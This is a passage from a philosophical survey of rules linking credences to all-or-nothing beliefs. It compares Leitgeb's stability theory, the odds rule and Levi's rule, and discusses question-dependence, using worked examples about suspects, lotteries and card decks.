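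Lin and Kelly show that the rules they recommend are exactly the ones that preserve this structure. The result is elegant, but I doubt it would have satisfied Levi. Projecting along straight lines from (0, 0, 0) keeps ratios fixed, so anyone who doubts that belief should depend on ratios can doubt the projection too. The result also gives no reason to prefer one value of t to another, whereas a comparison of gains and losses might have given one.

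### Two demands over time

A further objection to both the odds rule and Leitgeb's stability rule is that neither meets two natural demands together. The first is tracking for the plausibility order, which requires that after a person learns something, her new order is her old one with the excluded answers crossed off. The second is that nobody should believe a proposition in which her credence is below 0.5. The odds rule with a fixed t meets only the first. Leitgeb's rule meets the second, but when credences are updated by conditioning, the order it induces doesn't always change as tracking requires.

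One way to repair the odds rule is to raise t as the number of answers grows. If t equals the number of answers still possible, her credence in her strongest belief is always above 0.5. With this t, she has no opinion in the case with twenty-four answers.

But the letter case now raises a problem. With four suspects, t is 4, and the recipient believes "Ann, Ben or Cara". She then learns that Dan is innocent, which leaves three suspects and lowers t to 3. Ann is still 3.33 times as probable as Cara, but that is now enough to reject Cara. The recipient comes to believe "Ann or Ben" after learning something she already believed. This change could not be predicted from her old order, which did not rank Ann as more plausible than Cara.

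She could instead keep the value of t that she started with. Then someone who began with twenty-four answers and is now down to two, with credences of 0.91 and 0.09, would have no opinion, because 0.91 is only about ten times 0.09 and her t is still 24. Someone with the same credences who had considered only those two answers from the start would believe the first. Their beliefs would differ because of how many answers they once considered, so that number would have to count as another parameter.

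An order over all the propositions that can be built from the answers, not just the answers themselves, can meet both demands. It can compare the front-runner at 0.31 with "one of the other twenty-three" at 0.69, which an order of single answers leaves out. The odds rule and the stability rule both have versions that use such an order and still avoid the lottery paradox. But the order is much larger, since twenty-four answers yield more than sixteen million propositions. Unless it has a shorter description, revising beliefs with it may not take much less effort than conditioning twenty-four credences.

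## Believing what stays probable whatever one learns

Under the odds rule, someone can believe that Alice or Bob owns a Ford and then drop the belief after learning that Alice doesn't. Leitgeb's stability rule prevents this by making belief harder to acquire. It allows the belief only if the person would still be confident of it after learning that Alice doesn't own a Ford.

A proposition X is stable at a threshold t (at least 1/2 and below 1) if the credence in X given E is above t for every E that is compatible with X and has a credence above 0. The evidence has to be compatible with X because nothing uncertain stays probable once a person learns that it is false. Learning nothing new counts too, so X must already have a credence above t. The idea goes back to Brian Skyrms's notion of resiliency from the 1970s. Under the rule Leitgeb proposed in 2013, a person's strongest belief is the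 strongest stable proposition.

### A test for stability

If there are finitely many possibilities, we can tell whether X is stable without checking every possible piece of evidence. X is stable exactly when each possibility in X has a credence greater than t/(1 − t) times the total credence of the possibilities outside X. This follows from considering the evidence compatible with X that would lower its probability the most.

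1. The worst evidence rules out as much of X as it can and nothing outside X. It leaves one possibility w from X, together with everything outside X.
2. After learning this, the person's credence in X is p(w) / (p(w) + p(outside)).
3. That is above t exactly when p(w) is greater than t/(1 − t) times p(outside).

It is enough to check the least probable possibility in X, since the others then pass as well. For the letter:

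| Proposition | Least probable suspect in it | Total credence outside it | Ratio | Stable when t is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | never |
| Ann or Ben | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | below 0.60 |
| Ann, Ben or Cara | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | below 0.75 |
| Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan | 0.05 | 0 | none | any value |

With t at 0.5, the ratio has to be above 1, so the recipient believes "Ann or Ben". With t at 0.7, it has to be above 2.33, so she believes only "Ann, Ben or Cara". From 0.75 upwards she has no opinion. If she learns that Ann is innocent, her credence in "Ann or Ben" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, which is too low for a threshold of 0.7. Learning that the writer was Cara or Dan lowers her credence in "Ann, Ben or Cara" the most, but only to 0.75.

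In the Ford example, with credences of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody, the ratio for "Alice or Bob" is 3. Someone with t at 0.7 believes that Alice or Bob owns a Ford, and if she learns that Alice doesn't, she concludes that Bob does. Someone with t at 0.8 doesn't believe that Alice or Bob owns one, though her credence in it is 0.9.

The rule requires a strongest stable proposition, and there always is one, because given any two stable propositions, one entails the other. Suppose X and Y were both stable and neither entailed the other. Then X would contain some possibility x that Y does not, and Y would contain some possibility y that X does not. If the person learned that the truth was x or y, her credences in X and Y would both have to be above 1/2. But exactly one of X and Y would then be true, so the two credences would have to add up to 1, which is impossible if both are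 above 1/2.

The stable propositions therefore form a chain, each inside the next. The largest is the set of all possibilities, which is always stable, so the rule always returns something consistent. In a fair lottery, it is the only stable proposition. Any ticket a person kept open as a possible winner would have to be more probable than all the rejected tickets together, but it is no more probable than any one of them. Leitgeb (2012) defends this result in the slides *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, saying that such credences give a person little hint about what to believe, so she should be cautious.

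### A rule and a constraint

Under the 2013 rule, credences determine beliefs once t is fixed. In his later book, Leitgeb defends a weaker claim he calls the Humean thesis. On this thesis, a person believes a proposition exactly when her credence in it is above t given anything she doesn't disbelieve.

Belief appears on both sides of this definition, so, like an equation, it can have several solutions. In the letter example with t at 0.5, the recipient's strongest belief could be "Ann or Ben". She then disbelieves "Cara or Dan", so her belief doesn't have to survive learning it. Her strongest belief could also be "Ann, Ben or Cara". She then doesn't disbelieve "Cara or Dan", and because "Ann or Ben" would not survive learning that, she is right not to believe "Ann or Ben". Having no opinion is also a solution. Mierzewski explains that the thesis requires only that the strongest belief be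 stable, so it can be any proposition in the chain.

The letter shows that fixing the threshold doesn't make the thesis give a unique set of beliefs, contrary to what Douven and Rott write. This doesn't affect their comparisons of the rules, which depend only on whether some uncertain proposition is stable.

The Humean thesis allows a person to believe a stable proposition weaker than the strongest one, but Mierzewski gives a simple argument that she should believe the strongest. If stably high probability is enough for belief, she should believe every stable proposition, including the strongest, and by closure everything it entails. The Humean thesis does not assume that stability is enough. It requires her beliefs as a whole to be stable and leaves her to decide how bold to be. This makes the thesis easier to accept, but it also allows three different answers to the question of what the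 recipient should believe.

Leitgeb gives several arguments for stability. According to Mierzewski, *The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb 2014) presents stability as a way to keep errors small when a person approximates her credences by all-or-nothing beliefs. The best-known argument connects stability with the threshold rule.

### A threshold that fits the beliefs

Call a person's strongest belief S and her credence in it s, and suppose that s is above 1/2 and that no possibility has credence 0. Leitgeb proves that the following two descriptions always go together:

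- Her beliefs obey closure, and she believes everything with a credence of at least s.
- She believes exactly what S entails, and S is stable at 1/2.

The proof is short. Whatever S entails is at least as probable as S, so it reaches the threshold s. The two descriptions can therefore differ only if something that S doesn't entail also reaches s. This is impossible exactly when every possibility in S has a credence above 1 − s, because if one had a credence of 1 − s or less, its negation would reach s. Since 1 − s is the total credence outside S, this condition is the test for stability with t at 1/2.

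So the threshold rule is compatible with closure, as long as the threshold suits the credences. Seven sets of threshold beliefs fit the recipient's credences, and exactly three obey closure. Their strongest beliefs are "Ann or Ben" (threshold 0.80), "Ann, Ben or Cara" (0.95) and the full list of suspects (1).

*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* defines a step as an answer that is more probable than all the less probable answers put together. Some threshold below 1 gives deductively closed beliefs that go beyond certainties exactly when the credences have a step. The recipient's credences have two steps, at Ben (0.30 against 0.20) and at Cara (0.15 against 0.05). *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the closed sets of threshold beliefs match the propositions stable at 1/2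 one to one. The match depends on the value 1/2, since "Ann or Ben" gives closed beliefs at a threshold of 0.80 but isn't stable at 0.80.

The 2025 paper also describes how evidence can make a person's beliefs closed when they weren't before. When she learns something she didn't believe, she raises her credence in it only to the threshold, not to certainty, and rescales her other credences. Suppose the recipient's threshold is 0.85, so that she believes "not Dan" and "not Cara" but not "Ann or Ben". A hint then raises her credence in "Ann or Ben" from 0.80 to 0.85. Her credence in "not Ben" is now 0.68, her beliefs are exactly what "Ann or Ben" entails, and closure holds. This works only if every possibility that the evidence leaves open is probable enough, and her strongest belief is then the evidence itself.

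A threshold chosen to equal the credence in one's strongest belief may not explain that belief. If everyone who passed an exam scored higher than everyone who failed, we can call the lowest passing score the pass mark. That is informative, because some exams are not like this, but it doesn't follow that the examiners used a pass mark. Likewise, the recipient who believes "Ann or Ben" has a threshold of 0.80 in the sense that 0.80 separates what she believes from what she doesn't. On Leitgeb's theory, her belief is justified because it is stable.

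If the threshold came first, it would be a strange standard. Someone who wanted a credence of 0.85 before believing anything about the letter would have to relax to 0.80 or tighten to something above 0.85, because a threshold of 0.85 breaks closure. With slightly different credences, different thresholds would break closure. It is hard to see why the standards of caution open to a person should depend on how likely she thinks it is that Cara wrote a letter. The theorem therefore explains why people who reason from stable beliefs look as if they follow a threshold, but a defender still has to argue for stability on other grounds.

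### Revising stable beliefs

One such ground is that stable propositions fit the AGM theory of belief revision. With t at 0.5, the recipient's chain ranks Ann and Ben first, Cara second and Dan third. When she learns something, she believes that the letter was written by one of the remaining suspects in the highest rank that still has any. If she learns that Ann is innocent, she believes Ben wrote it. If she learns that Ann and Ben are both innocent, she believes Cara did.

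Leitgeb proves that a person's revisions meet two demands exactly when they come from a chain of propositions stable at t. The revisions must satisfy the AGM postulates, including those for evidence that contradicts her beliefs, and whatever she would believe on learning E must have a credence above t given E. She may leave out some links and use coarser ranks, but there is only one finest chain.

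He illustrates this with an episode in astronomy that John Dorling reconstructed probabilistically in 1979. The astronomer has credences in the relevant part of Newtonian mechanics, the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction is negligible, and an observation about the long-term acceleration of the moon. With t at 3/4, her strongest belief before the observation has a credence of about 0.998 and leaves open five combinations of these three being true or false. The observation is true in only one of the five, where the mechanics is also true and tidal friction is not negligible. So when she learns of the observation, she keeps believing the mechanics and gives up the auxiliary hypothesis. She reaches this conclusion without calculating, and her credence in it is about 0.90.

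But revising by ranks doesn't always agree with conditioning. Suppose the recipient, with t at 0.5, hears from a reliable colleague that the writer was Ann or Ben, which she already believes. If she revises by ranks, her beliefs don't change. If she conditions, her credence in "Ann" rises to 0.625, which makes "Ann" stable, so by the stability rule she now believes that the writer was Ann.

The disagreement always has this form. If S is stable and E is compatible with it, "S and E" is stable after conditioning on E, because each possibility in "S and E" is still more probable than all the possibilities in E but outside S combined. The strongest stable proposition is therefore "S and E" or something stronger. A person who recomputes her beliefs with the stability rule never violates Preservation, but she may come to believe more than her old beliefs and the evidence entail, which violates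 Inclusion. Lin and Kelly's theorem implies that she must violate one of the two.

This is awkward for the 2013 rule, because Leitgeb's argument in *The Review Paradox* assumes that learning what one already believes changes nothing. The Humean thesis does better, because "Ann or Ben" is still stable after the colleague's news and the recipient may keep it as her strongest belief. Her beliefs then depend on her past as well as her credences. Someone who had started with 0.625 for Ann and 0.375 for Ben could equally well believe "Ann".

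Perhaps the trouble comes from treating evidence as certain. Flaminio and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Delgrande, Lakemeyer, Pagnucco and Sack, in which a person raises her credence in the evidence to some value s below 1 and keeps the odds within it unchanged. They ask whether some s makes the strongest stable proposition agree with revision by ranks. For some credences, no s does. Suppose four answers have credences of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, so that the first three share the top rank, and the person learns that the truth is one of the first two. Revising by ranks, she should believe only that. This proposition becomes stable when s is above 0.75, but the first answer alone becomes stable at the same point, so the first answer is the strongest stable proposition. Flaminio and colleagues offer a generalised method that always gives an answer, but it doesn't always satisfy Inclusion.

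### Forgetting the numbers

Mierzewski (2018), in *Probabilistic Stability*, shows that raising the stability threshold t does not in general restore the agreement with AGM. It would help the recipient, because "Ann" at 0.625 is no longer stable if she raises t to 0.65 after the colleague's news. But suppose her credences had been 0.50 for Ann, 0.19 for Ben, 0.17 for Cara and 0.14 for Dan. With t at 0.5, her strongest belief is "Ann, Ben or Cara". If she learns that Cara is innocent, revision by ranks gives "Ann or Ben". After conditioning, "Ann or Ben" is stable only for t below about 0.576, while "Ann" is stable for t below about 0.602. So whenever "Ann or Ben" is stable, the stronger "Ann" is too, and no threshold makes the rule return "Ann or Ben".

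Mierzewski supposes that a person remembers her ranks but has forgotten her credences. She reconstructs her credences using the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits what she knows. He proves that if she then conditions these credences on new evidence and applies the stability rule, her revisions are exactly those of AGM.

This works in the letter example because the recipient's ranks don't distinguish Ann from Ben, so the most even distribution makes them equally probable. When she learns that it was one of them, each has a credence of 0.5 and neither is stable alone, so she still believes only "Ann or Ben". The extra belief in the original case arose because Ann was more probable than Ben, which she has forgotten.

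This connects the two theories and fits the idea that people use beliefs when they can't keep track of credences. It is less reassuring for someone who still has her credences, because she knows that Ann is more probable than Ben and has no reason to pretend otherwise.

In a 2025 paper, Mierzewski instead asks which revisions the stability rule produces. A revision plan assigns a strongest belief to each piece of evidence. He proves a representation theorem that specifies exactly which plans could come from applying the stability rule to some set of credences. In principle, a person could therefore follow such a plan without using numbers and still agree perfectly with conditioning.

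She couldn't do this with a plausibility order over the answers, though she can under the odds rule. On learning "Ann or Ben", the recipient comes to believe "Ann", so the order would have to place Ann above Ben. But an order that did so would have excluded Ben from the start. Under the stability rule, whether Ben stays open depends on how he compares with several other suspects together. Mierzewski's conditions therefore concern comparisons between groups of answers. He adapted them from axioms that Dana Scott gave in 1964 for judgments that one event is more probable than another. Remembering enough of these comparisons may be no easier than remembering the credences.

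The rule also violates Case Reasoning. If the recipient learned that the writer was Ann or Ben, she would believe "Ann", and so "not Ben". If she learned that the writer was Cara or Dan, she would be certain of "not Ben". Yet now, with t at 0.5, she has no belief about whether Ben is innocent. Her credence in his innocence is above the threshold she is using, though a defender can say it is only 0.70. The rule withholds belief only because of how the rest is distributed.

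### Small changes in credence

The credences of 0.50, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 also show how abruptly the rule's output can change. With t at 0.5, the recipient's strongest belief is "Ann, Ben or Cara", which has credence 0.86. If 0.01 moves from Dan to Ann, "Ann" becomes stable and is now her strongest belief, with credence 0.51. She then believes that Ben and Cara are innocent, though her credences in their innocence are still 0.81 and 0.83.

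Part of this complaint applies to any acceptance rule. Credences vary continuously and there are only sixteen propositions a rule could return, so beliefs have to jump somewhere. Dietrich and List's result also shows that closed beliefs that go beyond certainties can't depend on each proposition's credence alone.

The size of the jump is harder to defend. The recipient goes from three suspects to one without ever believing "Ann or Ben". The odds rule also jumps, but it rejects the other suspects one at a time as Ann's lead grows, unless two of them are equally probable. In Dorst's lottery, Steve holds 500 of the 1,000 tickets and 500 other people hold one each. Someone with t = 0.5 has no opinion about who will win, but if Steve buys a ticket from one of the others, she believes that he will.

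The Humean thesis makes the jump less abrupt only when credence rises. When the recipient's credence in "Ann" rises to 0.51, she may keep believing "Ann, Ben or Cara", which is still stable. But if she already believes "Ann" and her credence in it falls back to 0.50, she has to give up that belief.

### How little it lets people believe

In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Rott argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. He and Douven include the stability rule in their comparison of the odds and threshold rules. The table shows the share of credence distributions for which each rule allows at least one uncertain belief.

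| Answers | Threshold | Threshold rule | Odds rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 99% | 86% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 51% | 39% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 78% | 54% | 16% |

The odds rule allows every uncertain belief that the stability rule allows, and the threshold rule allows every uncertain belief that the odds rule allows. The stability and odds rules differ when three answers have credences of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 and the threshold is 0.8. The odds rule rejects the third answer because it is only a fifth as probable as the first, below the limit of a quarter at this threshold. The stability rule keeps the third answer because the second is only three times as probable as the third, and rejecting the third would require it to be more than four times as probable.

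A fourth answer makes uncertain beliefs more common under the threshold and odds rules but less common under the stability rule. Many of the beliefs the stability rule still allows are also very modest. With three answers and a threshold of 0.9, a person has uncertain beliefs in 18% of cases, but she believes a full answer in only 3% of cases. In the rest she rejects just the least probable answer. With n answers at this threshold, the chance that she can reject that answer alone is n/(9n − 8), since the next least probable answer has to be more than nine times as probable. This chance approaches 1/9 as n grows, so the stability rule doesn't become equivalent to the certainty rule, but when a question has many answers she can hardly ever reject more than one or two.

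A defender can object to the comparison because a threshold of 0.9 is much more demanding for stability than for credence, and Leitgeb's theorem about closure needs stability only at 1/2. At that value, nearly every distribution allows some uncertain belief. But it also lets the recipient believe "Ann" at 0.51, and it doesn't remove the difficulty with large questions. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* shows that if a closed set of threshold beliefs leaves n answers open, its strongest belief needs a credence above n/(n + 1). Someone who leaves twenty answers open must be more than 95% sure that the truth is among them. For stability at 0.9, the same reasoning requires more than 99.4%.

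In Genin's example, a doctor has a credence of 1/2ⁿ that her patient will survive exactly n months. Under the odds rule, she can believe "at most ten months", which has a probability of 99.9%. The stability rule doesn't let her believe it at any threshold, because the tenth month would have to be more probable than all the later months together, and both have a credence of 1/1,024. The same tie occurs at every month, and a stable proposition can't leave out a month that is more probable than one it includes. The only stable proposition is therefore the trivial one, and the Humean thesis gives her no other option.

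Leitgeb's defence of caution in lotteries doesn't seem to apply here, because the doctor's credences give her a very strong hint. One could reply that her confidence is fragile, since her credence in "at most ten months" would drop to 1/2 if the patient were still alive after nine months. But she gives the patient only a 1 in 512 chance of living that long, and few ordinary beliefs would survive evidence so unlikely.

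Changing her credences slightly doesn't give her the belief either. Suppose she gives the first month a credence of q and each later month 1 − q times the credence of the month before. Her credence in any month is then q/(1 − q) times her total credence in all later months. If t is 0.5 and q is 0.51, every proposition of the form "at most k months" is stable, so the rule returns the strongest of them, and she believes that the patient will survive exactly one month. If q is 0.50, she has no opinion. No value of q makes "at most ten months" her strongest belief.

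She can believe that the patient will survive at most ten months if she stops distinguishing the months and asks only whether the patient will survive more than ten. The proposition is then stable at any threshold up to 0.999. But her credence in it has not changed, so whether she believes it depends on which question she asks.

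## Levi's rule and the choice of question

Under the stability rule, the doctor has no opinion if she asks exactly how many months her patient will live, but she can form one if she asks only whether he will live more than ten. Isaac Levi's theory made belief depend on the question from the start. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), a person forms beliefs to answer a question. What she should believe depends on which answers she is considering, her credences in them, and how much risk of error she will accept for an informative answer.

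### Information without error

Levi treats believing as a decision problem. The letter's recipient can choose any of the sixteen propositions as her strongest belief, and she wants that belief to be true and informative. Levi measures how informative a belief is by what it rules out. If the four names are equally informative, each name a belief rules out adds 1/4 to its score. "Ann" then scores 3/4, "Ann or Ben" scores 1/2, and having no opinion scores 0. A contradiction rules out everything and scores 1.

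His rule follows from combining the two aims:

1. Give truth a weight of α and information a weight of 1 − α. If a belief X is true, its value is α plus (1 − α) times its information. If it is false, its value is only the second part.
2. Let p(X) be her credence in X and m(X) the share of the answers that X leaves open, so that its information is 1 − m(X). The expected value of believing X is αp(X) + (1 − α)(1 − m(X)).
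3. Dividing by α and subtracting a constant doesn't change which belief comes out best. This leaves p(X) − q·m(X), where q = (1 − α)/α.
4. Both p(X) and m(X) are sums over the answers that X leaves open. She therefore does best to keep every answer whose credence is at least q times its share, and to reject the rest. (An answer exactly at the limit doesn't affect the total, and Levi keeps it.)

With n equally informative answers, she rejects those with a credence below q/n.

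The number q measures her boldness. In 1967 Levi called it a degree of caution, which was confusing, since a higher q means less caution. He caps q at 1 because he thinks no false belief should be worth more than a true one. The least valuable true belief is having no opinion, worth α, and the most valuable false one is the contradiction, worth 1 − α, so α has to be at least 1/2, which means q is at most 1. The cap also keeps her beliefs consistent. The credences of n answers average 1/n, so at least one answer has a credence of q/n or more and isn't rejected.

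The table gives p(X) − q·m(X) for the recipient's best options.

| Strongest belief | q = 1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Ann or Ben | **0.30** | 0.55 |
| Ann, Ben or Cara | 0.20 | **0.575** |
| No opinion | 0 | 0.50 |

When q is 1, the limit is 0.25 and she believes "Ann or Ben". When q is 0.5, the limit is 0.125 and she believes "Ann, Ben or Cara". When q is 0.2 or less, she has no opinion.

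Boldness also limits how improbable her strongest belief can be. Her credence in each rejected answer is below q times that answer's share, so her total credence in the rejected answers is below q, and her credence in what remains is at least 1 − q. The odds rule sets no such limit. In the case with one answer at 0.31 and twenty-three at 0.03 each, a person who follows Levi's rule believes the most probable answer only if her boldness is above 0.72.

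But belief is stronger on Levi's account than on Lin and Kelly's, because someone who accepts an answer becomes certain of it. She therefore conditions on it and can then apply the rule again. With q at 0.5, the recipient first rejects Dan. The credence for Cara rises to 0.158, but the limit for three answers is 0.167, so the recipient rejects Cara too and stops at "Ann or Ben". With q at 1, she rejects Cara and Dan, and then Ben, whose 0.375 is below the new limit of 0.5. She ends up certain that Ann wrote the letter, having started with a credence of 0.50. Levi allows this repetition in a 2005 paper, also called *Degrees of Belief*, and suggests treating the whole process as a single step. When the answers are equally informative, repeating the rule with q at 1 always leaves the most probable answer, or several if they are tied.

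Genin questions the values behind the rule. If Cara wrote the letter, "Ann" and "Ann or Ben" are both false, but Levi values "Ann" more because it is more informative. Many people would prefer the less opinionated error. Genin adds that someone might prefer an informative falsehood that is nearly true to a truth that is barely informative, a preference that Levi's limit on q rules out.

### Why Levi thought credence was not enough

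Someone who cared only about avoiding error would do best to believe as little as possible, since no claim is more probable than the claim that one of the answers is true. Anyone who believes more than she is certain of therefore risks error, and Levi thinks she must be able to say what she hopes to gain. His answer is information. But someone who cared only about information would do best to believe a contradiction. Levi makes this point against philosophers who tell us to infer the best explanation without saying how to weigh its merits against the risk of error.

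Levi doesn't think a high threshold solves the problem, because even a threshold high enough to guarantee consistent beliefs may not guarantee closure. Deriving the threshold from the value of true beliefs gives the believer something to gain, but it doesn't guarantee closure either.

Levi also rejects the idea that believing something is just judging it highly probable. He argues that we call people's beliefs true or false, but a judgement of probability is neither. A defender of the summary view could answer that "Ann or Ben" is true or false whatever the recipient means by accepting it.

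Levi concludes that "degree of belief" has more than one meaning. Credences guide a person's bets, while another scale measures how bold she would have to be to accept something. Dividing each suspect's credence by 1/4 gives 2 for Ann, 1.2 for Ben, 0.6 for Cara and 0.2 for Dan. The recipient rejects a suspect once her boldness is above that number, so she never rejects Ann or Ben. For Cara and Dan, her degree of belief that the suspect is innocent is 1 minus the number, or 0.4 for "not Cara" and 0.8 for "not Dan". On this scale, a conjunction has the same degree as its least believed part, so "neither Cara nor Dan" also gets 0.4. Small doubts therefore don't add up, and a threshold on this scale obeys closure.

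### Answers that say more than others

The four names are equally specific, but the answers to a question often aren't. Levi lets m differ between answers, as long as the shares add up to 1. The shares obey the laws of probability, but they aren't credences. They reflect how much a person would value an answer for its simplicity, its explanatory power, or even its fit with a political or religious agenda. Levi denies that valuing an answer more is a reason to think it more likely to be true.

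Suppose the physicist, whose credence is 0.30 in a theory and 0.70 in "anything else", assigns them shares of 0.1 and 0.9 because "anything else" is so uninformative. If her boldness, q, is 1, the limit for "anything else" is 0.9, so she rejects it and believes the theory. If q is 0.5, the limit is 0.45, and she has no opinion. So Levi's rule, like the weighted odds rule, can lead her to believe something she thinks is probably false, though with these shares only if q is above about 0.78.

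The rule therefore has three parameters besides the credences: the question, the shares and the boldness. Two recipients with the same credences can disagree about Ben, Cara or Dan because they value information differently. Levi thinks people may legitimately differ in this way, so he does not claim that credences determine beliefs.

### The same credences under different questions

The choice of question can change what a person believes even if the other parameters stay fixed. Suppose she asks which ticket will win a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Her credence that any given ticket will win is 0.01. With equal shares, Levi's limit is q/100, where q is her boldness. This is never above 0.01, so she rejects no ticket. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers and the limit is q/2. She then believes that ticket 1 will lose if q is above 0.02. Levi accepted this result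 in 1967, as Olsson (2006) notes in *Levi and the Lottery*.

The stability rule gives the same results. When she asks about all the tickets, only the trivial proposition is stable, but when she asks only about ticket 1, "ticket 1 will lose" is stable at any threshold below 0.99. The odds rule with t at 3 also gives these results, since on the second question losing is 99 times as probable as winning.

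Merging answers can also remove a belief. Under the odds rule with t at 3, the recipient believes "Ann or Ben" because Cara and Dan are each less than a third as probable as Ann. If she stops distinguishing Cara from Dan and asks "Ann, Ben or someone else?", her credence in the last answer is 0.20, which is more than a third of Ann's 0.50. She can no longer reject that answer, so she has no opinion, even though her credence in "Ann or Ben" is still 0.80.

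The table compares the rules, with equal shares for Levi's. The last row applies a threshold of 0.85 and adds whatever follows logically.

| Rule | Which of 100 tickets will win? | Will ticket 1 win? | Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan? | Ann, Ben or someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi, q = 1 | no opinion | it will lose | Ann or Ben | Ann |
| Levi, q = 0.5 | no opinion | it will lose | Ann, Ben or Cara | no opinion |
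| Odds, t = 3 | no opinion | it will lose | Ann or Ben | no opinion |
| Stability, t = 0.5 | no opinion | it will lose | Ann or Ben | Ann or Ben |
| Closed threshold, 0.85 | contradiction | it will lose | Ann or Ben | no opinion |

The oddest entry is in the top row, with three answers and q at 1. When the recipient stops distinguishing Cara from Dan, Levi's limit rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so she rejects Ben, whose probability is 0.30.

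The stability rule handles merging best, because it compares each answer it keeps with the total credence of all the answers it rejects, and merging rejected answers doesn't change that total. In general, someone who follows this rule never loses a belief by merging answers, unless the merged answers are too coarse to express it. She can gain beliefs by merging, as with ticket 1, and she can lose them by dividing answers more finely.

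Levi could remove some of this dependence by keeping the shares fixed when the question changes. "Ticket 1 will win" would then keep its share of 1/100 when she asks only about ticket 1, so she would have no opinion about it. Merging Cara and Dan would no longer affect Ben. But she would still have to decide which list sets the shares. If the suspects drew one of twenty cards to decide who would write the letter, and each card got an equal share, the shares would be 0.50 for Ann, 0.30 for Ben, 0.15 for Cara and 0.05 for Dan. These shares equal her credences, so she couldn't reject anyone, however bold she was.

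For a question with two answers, all these rules reduce to a threshold. With equal shares, Levi's rule lets a person believe the more probable answer if its credence is above 1 − q/2, which is 0.75 when q is 0.5. The odds rule with t at 3 also requires more than 0.75, and the stability rule requires more than its own t. So a person who asks separately whether each proposition is true comes very close to following Foley's threshold rule. This may explain why Foley's rule seems natural for single propositions and causes trouble only when people combine their answers.

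### What independence would cost

Lin and Kelly prove that no rule with certain other virtues can avoid depending on the question. They call a rule question-invariant if whether a person accepts a proposition depends only on her credence in it, whatever question she is asking. They note that such a rule would be easy to apply, that with it a person could keep her conclusions as her questions became more precise, and that scientists working on different questions could pool their results.

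Their theorem assumes that beliefs obey closure and that any answer can always be divided further. Suppose a question-invariant rule accepts at least two different answers to some three-answer question, each at some credence below 1. Then it accepts a contradiction for every question and every set of credences.

The proof resembles Dietrich and List's argument about propositionwise independence, in which the permitted doubt keeps doubling:

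1. If the rule accepts "Ann" at some credence below 1, it must also accept "Ann" at lower and lower credences, and eventually at 0.
2. It must then accept "Ann" at every credence.
3. The same is true of the second answer, say "Ben". Whatever her credences, the recipient must therefore accept that Ann wrote the letter and that Ben did.
4. A contradiction has a credence of 0 whatever the question, so by invariance she must accept it always.

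Requiring only that beliefs stay the same when a person makes her question finer or coarser would be no weaker. Any two questions on which she has the same credence in "Ann" are both finer versions of the question "Ann or not?", so her belief about Ann must be the same on all three.

Lin and Kelly therefore consider a one-way version, which requires only that a person never lose a belief when she makes her question finer. They show that this version also fails if the rule meets two conditions. First, it must obey the basic logic of conditional belief, which includes Or and the principle that nobody should give up a belief on learning something it entails. Second, it must accept each answer to some two-answer question at a credence below 1. In that case, there is a finer question and a set of at least three of its answers such that anyone who spreads all her credence over those answers must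 believe a contradiction.

Two familiar rules avoid these results. The certainty rule is question-invariant because it never accepts anything uncertain, and the threshold rule without closure is question-invariant because it checks each proposition separately. Lin and Kelly keep both closure and uncertain belief, and conclude that question-invariance would be nice but isn't rationally required. This fits their modest view of acceptance, on which an accepted proposition describes a person's credences in terms of the question she is asking. Their conclusion is less plausible if a belief is supposed to be a settled opinion about the world.

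### Evidence that cuts across the question

Question-dependence also weakens the odds rule's main advantage, which is that revising beliefs directly gives the same result as updating credences. That advantage holds only if the evidence rules out some answers and leaves the odds among the others unchanged.

*Belief Revision from Probability* gives a case that Ian Hacking used against Levi in 1967. You hold either a normal deck of 52 cards or one of 52 trick decks, each of which repeats a single card 52 times. Your credence in the normal deck is 1/5, and you divide the rest equally among the trick decks, so each gets about 0.015. The normal deck is therefore 13 times as probable as any trick deck. If you ask which deck you hold, you should believe it is the normal one under both the odds rule with t at 3 and Levi's rule with q at 1.

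Now you draw the seven of hearts. Only the normal deck and the seven-of-hearts deck are left, and the trick deck is four times as probable because it was certain to produce this card. Under either rule, you now believe that you hold a trick deck. Any other card would have had the same effect, so you began by believing that the deck was normal even though you could foresee that drawing a card would make you believe the opposite.

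A finer question prevents this. If you ask which deck you hold and which card you will draw, each combination of the normal deck and a card has a credence of about 0.004, a quarter of the credence of each trick deck. Under both rules, you should then believe from the start that you hold a trick deck.

But finer questions can make you lose beliefs that seem reasonable. If you are about to flip a fair coin 100 times, it seems sensible to believe that it won't land heads more than 90 times. You can believe this if your question is how many heads there will be. Yet seeing tails on the first flip changes the relative odds of 49 and 51 heads without ruling out either. According to *Belief Revision from Probability*, the only natural question that avoids such changes asks for the exact sequence of heads and tails. All the sequences are equally probable, so you would have no opinion about any of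 them and could no longer believe that there won't be more than 90 heads.

So the question has to be fine enough for orderly revision and coarse enough to allow some beliefs, and in this case no natural question is both. That paper drops the general requirement that evidence leave the odds unchanged. It adds that counterexamples are hard to sustain, because anyone who attends to a particular discovery tends to ask a finer question that takes it into account. That may well be true of conversations, but it doesn't help someone who can't predict what she will learn.

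### A framing effect or an answer to a question

One could object that all these rules build framing effects into rational belief. People show a framing effect when equivalent descriptions of a choice lead them to choose differently. The recipient's credence in "Ann or Ben" is 0.80 whether or not she distinguishes Cara from Dan, and she has learned nothing that bears on the matter.

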